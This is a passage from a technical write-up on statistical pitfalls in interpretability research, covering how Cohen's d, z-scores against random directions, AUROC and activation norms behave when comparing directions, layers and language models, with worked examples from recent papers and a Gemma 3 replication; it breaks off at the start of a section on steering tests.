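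Used alone, without any training on the reviews, the direction had an AUROC of 0.832, which corresponds to a d of about 1.4 under the normal model. So the separation along the direction is substantial, but nearly all of it is redundant. Radwan and colleagues similarly conclude that the direction carries detectable sentiment information but is not the only one that does. Henry instead measured the share of the separation between conditions that disappears when a direction is removed, which averaged 66.3% for concept directions.

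The supervised baseline is also uncertain. The valence paper reports an AUROC of 0.837 for a probe trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, which makes the nine-story direction look as good as full supervision, but an appendix reports 0.951 for the same number of labels at the same layer. That difference is more than 50 times the drop that produced the z of 9.8.

In a similar example from the paper, the researchers removed valence-related directions from networks that classify emotions from EEG (electrical activity measured on the scalp), this time without retraining. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on two data sets, 1.57 and 1.73 percentage points on average, but the mean z was 7.7 on the first and 23.6 on the second. The second z was higher mainly because the effects of the random directions varied less on that data set.

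The same paper also contains the opposite pattern, a large effect with an unremarkable z-score. Across 36 EEG classifiers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.885 with how closely a classifier's features matched the valence direction. A conventional test gave p = 7.8 × 10⁻¹³. But when the researchers replaced the valence direction with 1,000 random ones, the correlations had a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Against that distribution, the observed correlation has a z-score of only about 1.5 and is at the 93.5th percentile.

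The random correlations vary so widely because the comparison uses the average features of just nine emotion categories, which leaves few independent directions. The classifiers also belong to two families, one more accurate than the other, and the paper notes that the difference between families dominates the trend. Any direction on which the two families differ would therefore correlate with accuracy. The main text treats the result as not significant, although a figure caption calls the convergence specific to valence.

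### Training data inflate d

In the earlier noise example, the within-condition standard deviation is 1, so the training gap of 4.5 is also a d of about 4.5. With n examples per condition and D independent coordinates, the training d is about √(2D/n). Fitting the direction does not change the standard deviation in the denominator much, because in normal data the examples' deviations from their condition's mean are independent of the means. With D = 4,096 and n = 50, d is 12.8, and the two sets of training examples do not overlap.

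A real difference changes the training value surprisingly little when the sample is small. If the true Δ has length 2, so that the best possible direction has a d of 2.0, the training d is about √(4 + 2D/n). The held-out d is about 4/√(4 + 2D/n), because noise also tilts the fitted direction away from the true one. At width 4,096 this gives:

| Examples per condition | Training d, no real difference | Training d, true d of 2.0 | Held-out d, true d of 2.0 |
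|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With 50 examples, the training values of 12.8 and 13.0 are nearly identical, even though one case contains no signal. The held-out value is accurate for the fitted direction but understates how well the best direction would do.

The inflation is smaller in real activations because noise directions tend to align with high-variance directions, where the denominator of d is larger. Replacing D with the effective dimension D_eff gives a rough estimate of √(2D_eff/n). With D_eff = 40 and n = 50 examples per condition, noise alone gives a training d of about 1.3, which is still large by Cohen's standards.

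How much a direction overfits depends on whether the labels were used to find it. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions along which an instruction-tuned model's activations vary much more than those of its base model. They fitted the directions on half of a set of harmful and benign prompts and measured d on the other half. The held-out d was between 2.7 and 3.2 in the four main models, and the training d was only 0.07 higher than the held-out d on average across 14 models. This small gap suggests that their method, which uses the harmful and benign labels only to choose one tuning parameter, overfits little. It is little evidence about a difference of means, which uses the labels directly to find what separates the training examples.

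Choosing the layer with the largest d also inflates the estimate, even on held-out data. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built directions for states such as happy versus sad in eight models. For each direction, they picked the layer with the largest d on 20 held-out texts per pole, and they note that d at that layer is therefore optimistic. The selected values ranged from 1.54 to 6.29. With so few texts, the standard error is about 0.4 for a d of 2 and about 0.8 for a d of 6.29. Hedges' correction would lower these values by only 2%. A third set of texts, used only after choosing the layer, would give an unbiased estimate.

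### Choices that change d

Two researchers can compute different values of d from the same model and direction if they divide by different standard deviations. Suppose the gap is 2.0 and projections have a standard deviation of 2 for texts that contain the concept and 1 for neutral texts. Dividing by the neutral standard deviation gives a d of 2.0, dividing by the concept standard deviation gives 1.0, and pooling groups of equal size gives 1.26. If 90% of the examples are neutral, the pooled value rises to 1.75, because the pooled variance weights each condition by its size. The AUROC is 0.81 in every case, but the formula Φ(d/√2) gives 0.81 only for the d pooled with equal weights, 1.26.

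A larger discrepancy arises if the researcher uses the standard deviation of all examples together. For equal groups, the gap adds a quarter of its square to the variance, so the result is

d_total = d / √(1 + d²/4),

which cannot exceed 2. An ordinary d of 2.0 becomes 1.41, a d of 4.0 becomes 1.79 and a d of 10 becomes 1.96.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a common measure of bias in word vectors, uses this denominator. One version compares how strongly male and female names are associated with careers rather than families. It scores each name by its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words. The effect size is the male names' average score minus the female names' average score, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A WEAT effect size of 1.8 is therefore close to its maximum and corresponds to an ordinary d of 4.1. Under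 the normal model, a d of 4.1 gives an AUROC of 0.998, but misreading the 1.8 as an ordinary d would give 0.90.

Cohen's d also depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose that projections of single tokens have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.2 comes from differences between prompts and 0.8 from differences between tokens in the same prompt. If the class means are 2.0 apart and the units are tokens, d is 2.0. If the researcher first averages 20 independent tokens per prompt, the variance falls to 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 and d rises to 4.1. Both values are correct, but the first measures how well the direction classifies single tokens, and the second how well it classifies prompts.

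Treating tokens as units is an error when computing the t-statistic, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent. With 100 prompts per condition, using 2,000 tokens per condition would give a t of 63, which overstates the evidence, whereas using the 100 prompt averages gives 29.

Averaging over tokens can also lower d, because the gap between the class means varies from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found a peak d of 7.32 at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, 2.89 for the average over tokens, and 0.24 at the first token after the start marker. That first token comes before most of the request, so it can carry little information about whether the request is harmful.

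The choice of prompts affects the denominator of d. *Predicted as observed?* notes, in a general discussion of effect sizes, that d changes with the observed variance even if the mean difference is constant. Filling one template with different nouns produces less variation than collecting questions from real users. If the template halves the within-condition standard deviation and leaves the gap between means at 2.0, d doubles to 4.0, even though the direction is no better and may do worse on varied text.

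### Standardised and raw effects

Statisticians disagree about whether to standardise effects. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* sets out the argument in favour, which is that a standardised effect does not depend on the original measurement scale, so it can help researchers compare studies that measured the same thing differently.

Critics reply that removing the units does not make two studies comparable. The same three-kilogram difference gives a smaller d in a more varied sample, because d divides the difference by the standard deviation. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* traces the objection to 1969, when the statistician John Tukey wrote that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for interpreting data with correlation coefficients instead of unstandardised regression coefficients.

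Cuijpers (2021), in *Has the Time Come to Stop Using the “Standardised Mean Difference”?*, adds that the size of d does not show whether an effect matters to patients. Cuijpers also finds d very hard to explain to people outside research and suggests yes-or-no outcomes as an alternative.

Reporting raw gaps, as the critics prefer, works less well for activations because their units are arbitrary. But the unit stays the same within one model, at one layer and along one fixed direction. A researcher comparing two sets of prompts under those conditions should use the raw gaps, because a difference in d might only reflect a difference in how varied the prompts are.

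AUROC is closer to what Cuijpers recommends, since it is the probability of ranking a pair of examples correctly. Like d, it still depends on the variation among prompts. The most useful report gives the gap, the standard deviation in each condition and the number of independent prompts, so that a reader can calculate t, as well as d with any denominator.

### Comparing layers with d

Researchers often use d to find the layer at which a model represents a concept most clearly. Raw gaps are unsuitable because the scale of activations changes from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compared d with the AUROC of a trained probe at every layer of four small models. It used two collections of social media posts, one with 200 posts per condition and the other with 600 posts in total.

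To compute d, they took the difference of means between posts about self-harm and control posts, then projected the posts onto that difference. To compute the AUROC, they trained logistic regression on all coordinates with five-fold cross-validation, so each post was scored by a probe not trained on it.

The two measures peaked at different layers. On the larger collection, d in Llama 3.2-3B was highest in layer 14 of 28, at 2.20, while the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27, where it reached 0.972 and d was 2.08. The researchers suggest that the two methods capture complementary aspects of the representation. However, the difference between the two values of d is weak evidence, because with 300 posts per condition each value has a standard error of about 0.1. Using the same posts at both layers makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

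The disagreement was greater in Gemma-3-4B. On the smaller collection, it had the highest AUROC of the four models, 0.817, and the lowest d, 0.71. Under the normal model, a d of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. (The paper calls a d of 0.71 a large effect, although Cohen's threshold for a large effect is 0.8.) Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma spreads information about self-harm over many directions, which a probe can combine but a single mean difference cannot.

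That conclusion does not follow from the numbers. A linear probe also projects each activation onto one direction, so its AUROC of 0.817 shows that some single direction separates the posts well. The probe's direction separates them better than the difference of means does, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

A likely reason is that Gemma 3 models, including the 4-billion-parameter one, concentrate much of their activation variance in one coordinate, as Martorell and Bianchi found. When they used a plain difference of means, the separation between happy and sad texts, for example, could collapse or change sign over whole ranges of layers. They avoided this by dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's within-condition variance, which approximates the Σ⁻¹Δ direction of logistic regression. They studied other concepts and mostly middle layers, so their results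 do not prove that the same coordinate lowered d for self-harm. Computing d along the probe's own direction on held-out posts would test this explanation.

Overfitting may have widened the difference between Gemma and the other models. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe cross-validation for the probes but no held-out data for d. With 200 posts per condition, noise alone would give a d of about 1.0 on the training data if the effective dimension were 100, but only about 0.1 if one coordinate held nearly all the variance. If d was computed on the training data, overfitting would therefore have raised it least in a model like Gemma.

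A high d at a layer does not show that the model forms the concept there, even when d is computed on held-out data. Lee and colleagues warn that an early peak can reflect the format of the input. In one of their chat-formatted models, harmful and benign prompts were most separated in the first of 32 layers, before the network had done much processing.

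## Residual norm, variance and comparisons between models

Models differ in width and activation scale, so if a concept has a raw gap of 2 in one model and 12 in another, the second model does not necessarily represent the concept more clearly.

### What rescaling changes

The residual norm, ‖x‖, is the length of the residual-stream vector at a given layer and token. Multiplying every activation in a model by 10 multiplies both the gap w · Δ and the standard deviation within each condition by 10, so d stays the same. The z-score is also unchanged, by its formula, and so is AUROC, because the projections keep their order. A larger norm alone therefore does not make these measures incomparable between models.

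As with the final activation, the absolute scale in earlier layers is nearly arbitrary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the standard design, in which each block first applies RMSNorm to its input h:

RMSNorm(h) = √D × h/‖h‖.

This step discards the length of h. Multiplying the starting token vectors and the output of every block by 10 would make all activations ten times as long. Every block would still receive the same normalised input, and the predictions would not change, if we ignore the tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Two models that compute the same function can therefore have very different norms.

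Adding the same vector to every activation also leaves the gap, d, z and AUROC unchanged, because it shifts both conditions equally. But it can greatly change the norm, and therefore any measure that divides by the norm.

### Norm that varies between examples

Activation norm affects d when it varies between examples. To see by how much, write each projection as R × a, where R is the activation's norm and a is the projection of the activation scaled to unit length. Let R have mean r and standard deviation cr, so c is its coefficient of variation. Within a condition, let a have mean m and standard deviation s, and assume R and a are independent.

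1. The average of R² is r²(1 + c²), and the average of a² is s² + m².
2. Because R and a are independent, the average of (Ra)² is r²(1 + c²)(s² + m²).
3. The average of Ra is rm. Subtracting its square gives the variance:

Var(Ra) = r²[s²(1 + c²) + c²m²].

If both conditions have the same distribution of norms, the gap does not depend on c, so norm variation divides d by √(1 + c² + c²m²/s²). With m/s = 5 and c = 0.2, the divisor is √2.04, or 1.43, and d falls by 30%. If m were 0, the same variation in norm would lower d by only 2%.

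Most of the loss comes from the term c²m². Two texts with the same normalised projection can have different raw projections because one activation is longer. The effect is largest when activations have a large average component along w, which is common because activations often share a large mean. AUROC also falls, because differences in length change the order of the projections.

A difference in activation norm can also create a gap between conditions. Suppose m is 5 in both conditions but activations are on average 10% longer in one of them, perhaps because its prompts have a different format. The conditions then differ by about half a within-condition standard deviation, even though the normalised activations do not differ.

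### How much norm varies

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured c three-quarters of the way through seven models, using ten collections of text that included news, computer code and toxic comments. The last column below applies the formula to the last prompt token, assuming for illustration that m is five times s.

| Model | c, last prompt token | c, all prompt tokens | c, generated tokens | Illustrative loss in d |
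|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% | 65% |

At the last prompt token, norm variation would be a minor problem in the Llama and Qwen models and a serious one in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's norms vary more because it also normalises the output of each block. The value of c also depends on the text, and in Gemma it ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

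Pooling all prompt tokens raises c so much because a few tokens have far larger norms than the rest. If the first of 100 tokens has a norm 20 times that of the others, c is 159% even when the other 99 norms are identical. If a researcher compares one model at its last token with another averaged over the whole prompt, any difference may come from these high-norm tokens.

Results differ on whether norms vary less in larger models. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found c between 2.3 and 3.6% in seven models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192. In the models Guda used for the fit, c fell roughly in proportion to 1/√D, as expected if the coordinates varied independently. But in the Llama models Aparin and Gaintseva studied, c rose slightly from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

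The prompts probably explain much of the difference in level. Guda used 40 short questions, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4, with closely related instructions, and averaged over layers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found intermediate values. After the first three layers, c was at most 14.6% in any of eight models and at most 12.8% in Gemma-2-2B. Aparin and Gaintseva report 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it on prompts from the same test. A value of c from one study is therefore a poor estimate for another model, or even for the same model on other text.

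### Norm by layer and model size

The residual norm usually grows with depth because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured activations at the equals sign of sums and products. The mean norm grew between an early layer and a late one by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J 6B, 3.7 in Pythia 6.9B and 8.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Llama, a raw gap that grew 8.8-fold over the same layers would be no larger relative to the norm.

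Norm differs even more between models. Kumar and colleagues studied three models with the same width, 4,096, and found that norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama at matched depth. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) gives mean norms, measured halfway through the network, of 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 403.3 for Gemma-2-9B-it. Gemma's norm is 43 times Llama's, although its residual stream is narrower, with 3,584 coordinates.

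*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* nevertheless states that norm grows with model size. Some growth is to be expected if the typical size of one coordinate stays the same, because the norm then grows with √D, and going from a width of 1,024 to 8,192 would multiply it by 2.8. But models of similar size differ by much more than that. Establishing a trend would require several sizes from one model family, measured at the same relative depth and token position. Until then, researchers should measure the norm in each model rather than infer it from the number of parameters.

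Researchers should also record how they loaded the model. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a norm of about 430 for a Qwen model loaded with 4-bit weights, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models, and attributes the difference to compressing the weights. This would be surprising, because the compressed weights approximate the originals and should give activations of similar size. Loading the same model both ways and passing it the same prompts would show whether compression causes the difference.

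### Very large coordinates and attention sinks

In many models, a few coordinates take extreme values, called massive activations, at a few tokens. These often occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, such as the first token of a prompt.

Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates. A plot of norm by layer at such a token therefore shows a sudden rise, a plateau and a sudden fall, which may have nothing to do with the concept under study.

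*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds such values in six models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They appear once a single coordinate of the input to a particular block passes a threshold, rather than growing gradually with model size. Sun and colleagues also showed that a different normalisation design can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text.

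The ratio of the first token's norm to that of other tokens also varies between models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that this ratio peaks at 24.6 in Pythia-1.4B and 11.0 in Gemma-3-12B, but only at 3.9, 3.4 and 3.5 in Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Including the first token can change the sign of a result. In Gemma-3-12B, the paper's measure of effective depth was 17% below a reference value with the default averaging, but 42% above it when the analysis skipped the start token and 34% above it when the analysis normalised each token's length.

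Leaving out the first token does not solve the problem if some coordinates are also large at ordinary tokens. A large coordinate can be nearly constant relative to its own size and still vary much more than the others. Guda's argument that very large coordinates matter little for variance, because they stay roughly constant across inputs, therefore does not always hold. Suppose one coordinate averages 1,000 and the other 4,095 each have a standard deviation of 1. If the large coordinate's standard deviation is 2% of its mean, it accounts for 9% of the total variance. At 10%, it accounts for 71%. This may be why Reblitz-Richardson found that a few coordinates dominated the covariance in Qwen2.5-7B.

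### The illustrative example in a larger model

Suppose a researcher measures the same concept in the model from the earlier illustration and in a larger one. In each model, the direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean difference, but the larger model's activations have higher norms and vary more.

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Width, D | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Average norm | 40 | 300 |
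| Length of Δ | 2.5 | 15 |
| Within-condition standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
| Gap | 2 | 12 |
| Gap / norm | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Cohen's d | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| AUROC, if projections are normal | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| z against isotropic directions | 25.6 | 72.4 |
| z/√D | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The raw gap is six times as large, but the norm is 7.5 times as large, so the gap relative to the norm is a fifth smaller (6 / 7.5 = 0.8).

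Cohen's d falls because the standard deviation grows tenfold while the gap grows only sixfold. If the standard deviation had grown in proportion to the norm, it would be 7.5 and d would be 1.6. The further fall to 1.2 requires extra variation among examples, possibly in their norms. If m is five times s in the larger model, a coefficient of variation of 17% in the norm would be enough, but other differences between texts could produce the same fall.

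The z-score rises only because the larger model is wider. The cosine is 0.8 in both models, but z scales with the square root of width, and √8,192 is 2.83 times √1,024. An alignment of 0.8 is rarer among random directions in the wider space. However, the larger model separates the two conditions worse in this example, so a higher z-score does not imply better separation.

### Ways to compare models

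#### Unit-length activations

Dividing each activation by its norm removes both overall scale and variation in length. If norm variation caused the extra spread in the larger model, normalising would raise its d from 1.2 to 1.6. Kumar and colleagues repeated their whole analysis on unit-length activations because the geometric shapes they were looking for should not depend on the norm.

Scaling activations to unit length discards any information in their norm. To test how much information this is, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on raw activations, unit-length activations and the norm alone, using four data sets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Accuracy was almost the same for raw and unit-length activations, and close to chance for the norm alone, even in Gemma.

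Norm variation can still distort d. Training can find a probe direction along which the two conditions lie on either side of zero, so that m is small and the length of an activation barely affects its classification. A difference of means is fixed by the data and cannot be adjusted in this way. Two models could therefore have equally accurate probes and very different values of d along Δ.

Very large coordinates can also make normalisation fail. Suppose that one coordinate is constant at 300 and the rest of the activation has a norm of 40 that varies by 20%. The total norm is then about 303 and varies by only 0.4%, so dividing by it removes almost none of the variation. If instead the large coordinate varies by 10% and the norm of the rest is constant, dividing by the total norm introduces norm-related variation along directions perpendicular to that coordinate. When m is five times s, this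 lowers d by 11%.

#### Standardising each coordinate

Per-coordinate standardisation, which Reblitz-Richardson used to repair the null distribution, can also help compare models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in four base models and in models derived from them. With raw activations, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosines. Within one pair of models, the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out, and Tsatsos did not interpret them. After standardisation, the cosines from different versions of the procedure agreed to within 0.013 at the chosen layers.

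Standardising each coordinate changes the direction of a newly computed difference of means and the null distribution of random directions. An existing probe keeps the same scores, and therefore the same d and AUROC, if the researcher converts its weights to match. Standardising also makes the result depend on the model's coordinate axes and on the prompts used to compute the standard deviations, and it can magnify coordinates that are mostly noise. It does not remove variation in norm between examples, because it scales each coordinate by the same factor in every example.

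#### Gap over norm

Dividing the gap by the average norm removes the arbitrary unit but ignores the spread of the examples. In the illustration, the ratio falls by a fifth while d falls by two-fifths. The ratio is more useful for choosing how strongly to steer a model, where researchers often scale the added vector to the norm.

The ratio of the gap to the average norm is also sensitive to a constant offset. If every activation in the smaller model gained an extra coordinate with a constant value of 300, the average norm would rise from 40 to 303 and the ratio would fall from 0.05 to 0.007. The gap, the standard deviation and d would stay the same. Subtracting the mean activation before computing norms avoids this, but the result then depends on which texts are used to compute the mean.

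#### z over √D

For isotropic directions, z divided by √D is the cosine between w and the mean difference. This division removes the direct effect of width, but the other limits of z remain, such as that it does not account for the spread of the examples.

On held-out data, z also depends on the amount of training data. In the earlier noise model, with 100 examples per condition and a real difference of length 2, the cosine was about 0.16 and z about 5 at width 1,024. At width 8,192, the same difference would give a cosine of about 0.024 and a z of about 2.2. So z can fall as width increases, and dividing it by √D widens the gap between the two widths.

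#### Held-out AUROC

AUROC has no unit and means the same thing at every width, so it is the simplest measure to compare if the prompts are identical. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on prompts from XSTest, in which harmless requests deliberately contain alarming words. He then tested the probes on types of XSTest prompt they had not seen and on an independent set drawn mostly from OR-Bench.

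| Base model | Width | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,584 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The 32-billion-parameter model did best on both prompt sets. Width cannot explain its advantage over the 14-billion-parameter model, which is equally wide. The other models rank differently on the two sets, with Llama dropping from second place to last. A difference in AUROC between models on one set is therefore evidence about those prompts, and testing on a second set can show whether it holds more widely.

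AUROC still depends on the amount of training data. In the noise model above, a difference-of-means direction fitted to 100 examples per condition would have a held-out AUROC of about 0.72 at width 1,024 and 0.59 at width 8,192, although the best direction would reach 0.92 at both widths. Width usually lowers AUROC less in real activations, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Researchers can check whether they have enough training data by refitting the direction with more and more examples and seeing whether the AUROC has levelled off. When AUROC is close to 1, even large differences in d barely change it.

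#### A reference concept

A researcher can also measure a familiar concept, such as sentiment, in each model as a reference for the target. The reference should use the same layer, token position and number of examples. In the illustration, the target's d falls from 2.0 in the smaller model to 1.2 in the larger one. If sentiment's d fell from 4.0 to 2.4, the target's d would be half of sentiment's in both models, so the fall would not be specific to the target. If sentiment's d stayed at 4.0, the ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

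This method assumes that both models represent the reference concept equally well, but the larger model may represent it better. Errors in both estimates also affect the ratio. With 100 examples per condition, a ratio of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Using several reference concepts is safer than relying on one.

Tsatsos used 38 of them for a related purpose. When developers distilled the base models, training them on the output of a stronger model, the harmfulness direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation alone doesn't show that distillation changed how the models represent harm. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family.

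The angle between a direction in a base model and one in its distilled version is meaningful only because the distilled model starts from the base model's weights and keeps its width. The coordinates of unrelated models do not correspond, even when the models have equal width, so the cosine between their directions has no clear meaning.

Even where an angle is meaningful, it predicts performance poorly. If the examples in each class vary equally in all directions, a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference has a d of cos θ times the best possible value, or 87% of it at 30 degrees. In the distilled models, the original probes kept between 88 and 98% of the separation, more than cos θ in all four families, and their AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

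### A replication on Gemma 3 27B

These issues affect how to interpret a recent replication. In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its Claude models wrote out a sentence while following an instruction either to think about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums, or to avoid thinking about it. The models represented the concept more strongly under the first instruction. An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B with the same 50 concepts and 50 sentences, and measured the cosine between the activations and each concept's vector.

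The effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Claude Opus 4.1. In Opus, both conditions lay outside a band of one standard deviation around the cosines for unrelated baseline concepts, while in Gemma they lay almost entirely inside it. The researcher suspects that the difference comes from architecture, specifically Opus's much wider residual stream.

Width could have this effect because the standard deviation of random cosines is 1/√D, or 0.0136 at Gemma's width of 5,376. A wider model would have a narrower band, so the same cosine would stand out more. But halving the band takes a model four times as wide, so an effect halfway to the edge of the band would reach it only at that width. Anthropic does not publish the width of Opus. The baseline vectors also represent real concepts, so the band depends on how those concepts overlap and may not change with 1/√D.

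A large coordinate could produce the same pattern even if the models had the same width. For example, if thinking about a concept moves an activation of norm 40 by 2 along the concept's direction, the cosine rises by 0.05, or 3.7 times the random standard deviation at Gemma's width. If the activation also has a constant coordinate of 300, the same movement raises the cosine by only 0.0066, or half a standard deviation. A model without that coordinate would have to be 57 times narrower to show an effect this weak. Martorell and Bianchi found a dominant coordinate in Gemma 3 models, so this explanation is plausible, but it needs testing at the layer used in the replication.

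Differences in method could also contribute. In Gemma, concept vectors built with Anthropic's method were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text, so the researcher used vectors from another method, which gave stronger effects. The analysis also excluded sentences that Gemma had altered. Gemma altered the sentence in 712 of the 2,500 attempts to think about a concept, often by working the concept into it, and these may have been the cases with the strongest representations.

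The researcher was unsure whether the shaded bands in Anthropic's related plot of the effect by layer showed standard deviations or standard errors. A standard error over 50 concepts would be about a seventh of the standard deviation, and the researcher notes that the two plots would then match closely.

Other measurements on Gemma suggest that the cosine understates the effect. In one, a decoder turned each activation into a written description, and another language model scored how clearly the description referred to the concept. The average score per token was 54.4 out of 100 with a prompt to think about the concept, 1.2 with a prompt not to think about it, and 0.04 with a prompt that did not mention it. This test covered only 8 concepts and 16 sentences, and the decoder may amplify weak signals. Still, Gemma's width was the same in every test, so width does not prevent its activations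 from carrying the concept clearly.

The width hypothesis would be easier to test within one model family. A researcher could run the same prompts on Gemma 3 models of several sizes, subtract the mean activation and standardise the coordinates, then compute a held-out AUROC for "think" against "no mention" in each model. If the AUROC stayed the same while the effect grew relative to the random band, width would be a good explanation. If the AUROC rose too, the larger models would also be separating the conditions better, which a narrower band cannot explain.

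## Random directions in steering and ablation tests

Gaps, z-scores and AUROCs only describe a model's activations. To test whether the model uses a direction to produce its output, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a vector along the direction, and ablation removes each activation's component along it. Both tests need a comparison with other directions, because almost any large change to the activations affects the output.

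### Why a model may not use a direction

A probe can detect a concept along a direction that later layers do not use. Let y be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and let g be the gradient of y with respect to the activation. A short step of length L along w changes y by about L × (g · w). How well w separates the conditions depends on Δ and Σ, which do not appear in this expression. A direction can therefore separate the conditions perfectly and still be perpendicular to g.

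Suppose two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, both encode whether a statement is true, but later layers use only f₁. Along each direction, the means for true and false statements are 2.0 apart, and the within-condition standard deviation is 1.0. Both directions have a d of 2.0 and an AUROC of 0.92, and both would pass a shuffled-label test. Steering along f₁ changes the model's answer, but steering along f₂ has no effect on it. The difference of means points halfway between the two directions, so a step along it has 71% of the effect of an equally long step along f₁.

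An intervention on a direction can fail to change the answer even if the model uses that direction. For example, if later layers read both f₁ and f₂ and either one is enough to produce the answer, ablating f₁ leaves the answer unchanged.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports a case where a concept was easy to read from single neurons but hard to control through them. Fixing the value of the neuron most selective for a concept made the text worse without moving it towards the concept. Adding a direction that spans many coordinates did steer the text. Choosing neurons for their selectivity also inflated the selectivity measured. In one model, on a scale equivalent to Cohen's d, it was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on held-out data.

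### Random vectors of equal length

A random-direction test for steering works like the one for gaps, but the statistic is the change in the output. The researcher scales w and each random direction to a chosen length L, then adds them one at a time at the same layer and tokens, using the same prompts and random seeds.

Equal length matters because longer vectors usually have larger effects. If a researcher adds a raw mean difference of length 15 and compares it with random vectors of length 1, the mean difference may have a larger effect only because it is 15 times as long.

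For short steps, the algebra is the same as for the gap, with g in place of Δ. The random effects average zero, and z = √D × cos(w, g). Longer steps push activations outside their normal range, so the random effects may no longer average zero.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested whether language directions help a model solve maths problems. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. Each language's vector was the average activation for text in that language minus the average for the same text in English. They also tried other languages' vectors and random vectors, all rescaled to the length of the target language's vector.

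| Vector added | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | – |
| The language's own | 65.87% | 4.86 |
| Nearest other language's | 63.59% | 2.58 |
| Random, mean of three draws | 62.43% | 1.42 |
| Most distant language's | 62.10% | 1.09 |

Steering with the language's own vector gained 4.86 points, but only 3.44 of those depend on the direction, because random vectors produced the rest of the gain on average. The language's own vector beat the random average in 10 of the 12 languages and tied in Spanish. It lost in Japanese, where no setting had helped on the validation questions, so the method left the model unsteered.

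The gain from random vectors may be noise. The scores move in steps of 1/84, which implies 84 test questions per language. If the answers were independent, each average in the table would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Using the same questions for every vector makes the comparisons more precise, but three random draws give little information about how much random directions vary.

The search for settings could also favour the learned vectors. Kirtane and Huang tried 96 combinations of layer, strength and token position with each language's vector and kept the one that worked best on validation questions. If they reused these settings for the random vectors, they tuned the settings only for the learned ones. A stricter control would run the same search for each random vector.

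Isotropic vectors can also be too weak a control even when their lengths match, as Lee and Heimersheim found for differences between real activations in GPT-2. The vectors from other languages partly address this because they are differences between averages of real activations. Using real activations was not enough by itself, since the most distant language's vector did no better than a random one.

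### When a random direction changes behaviour

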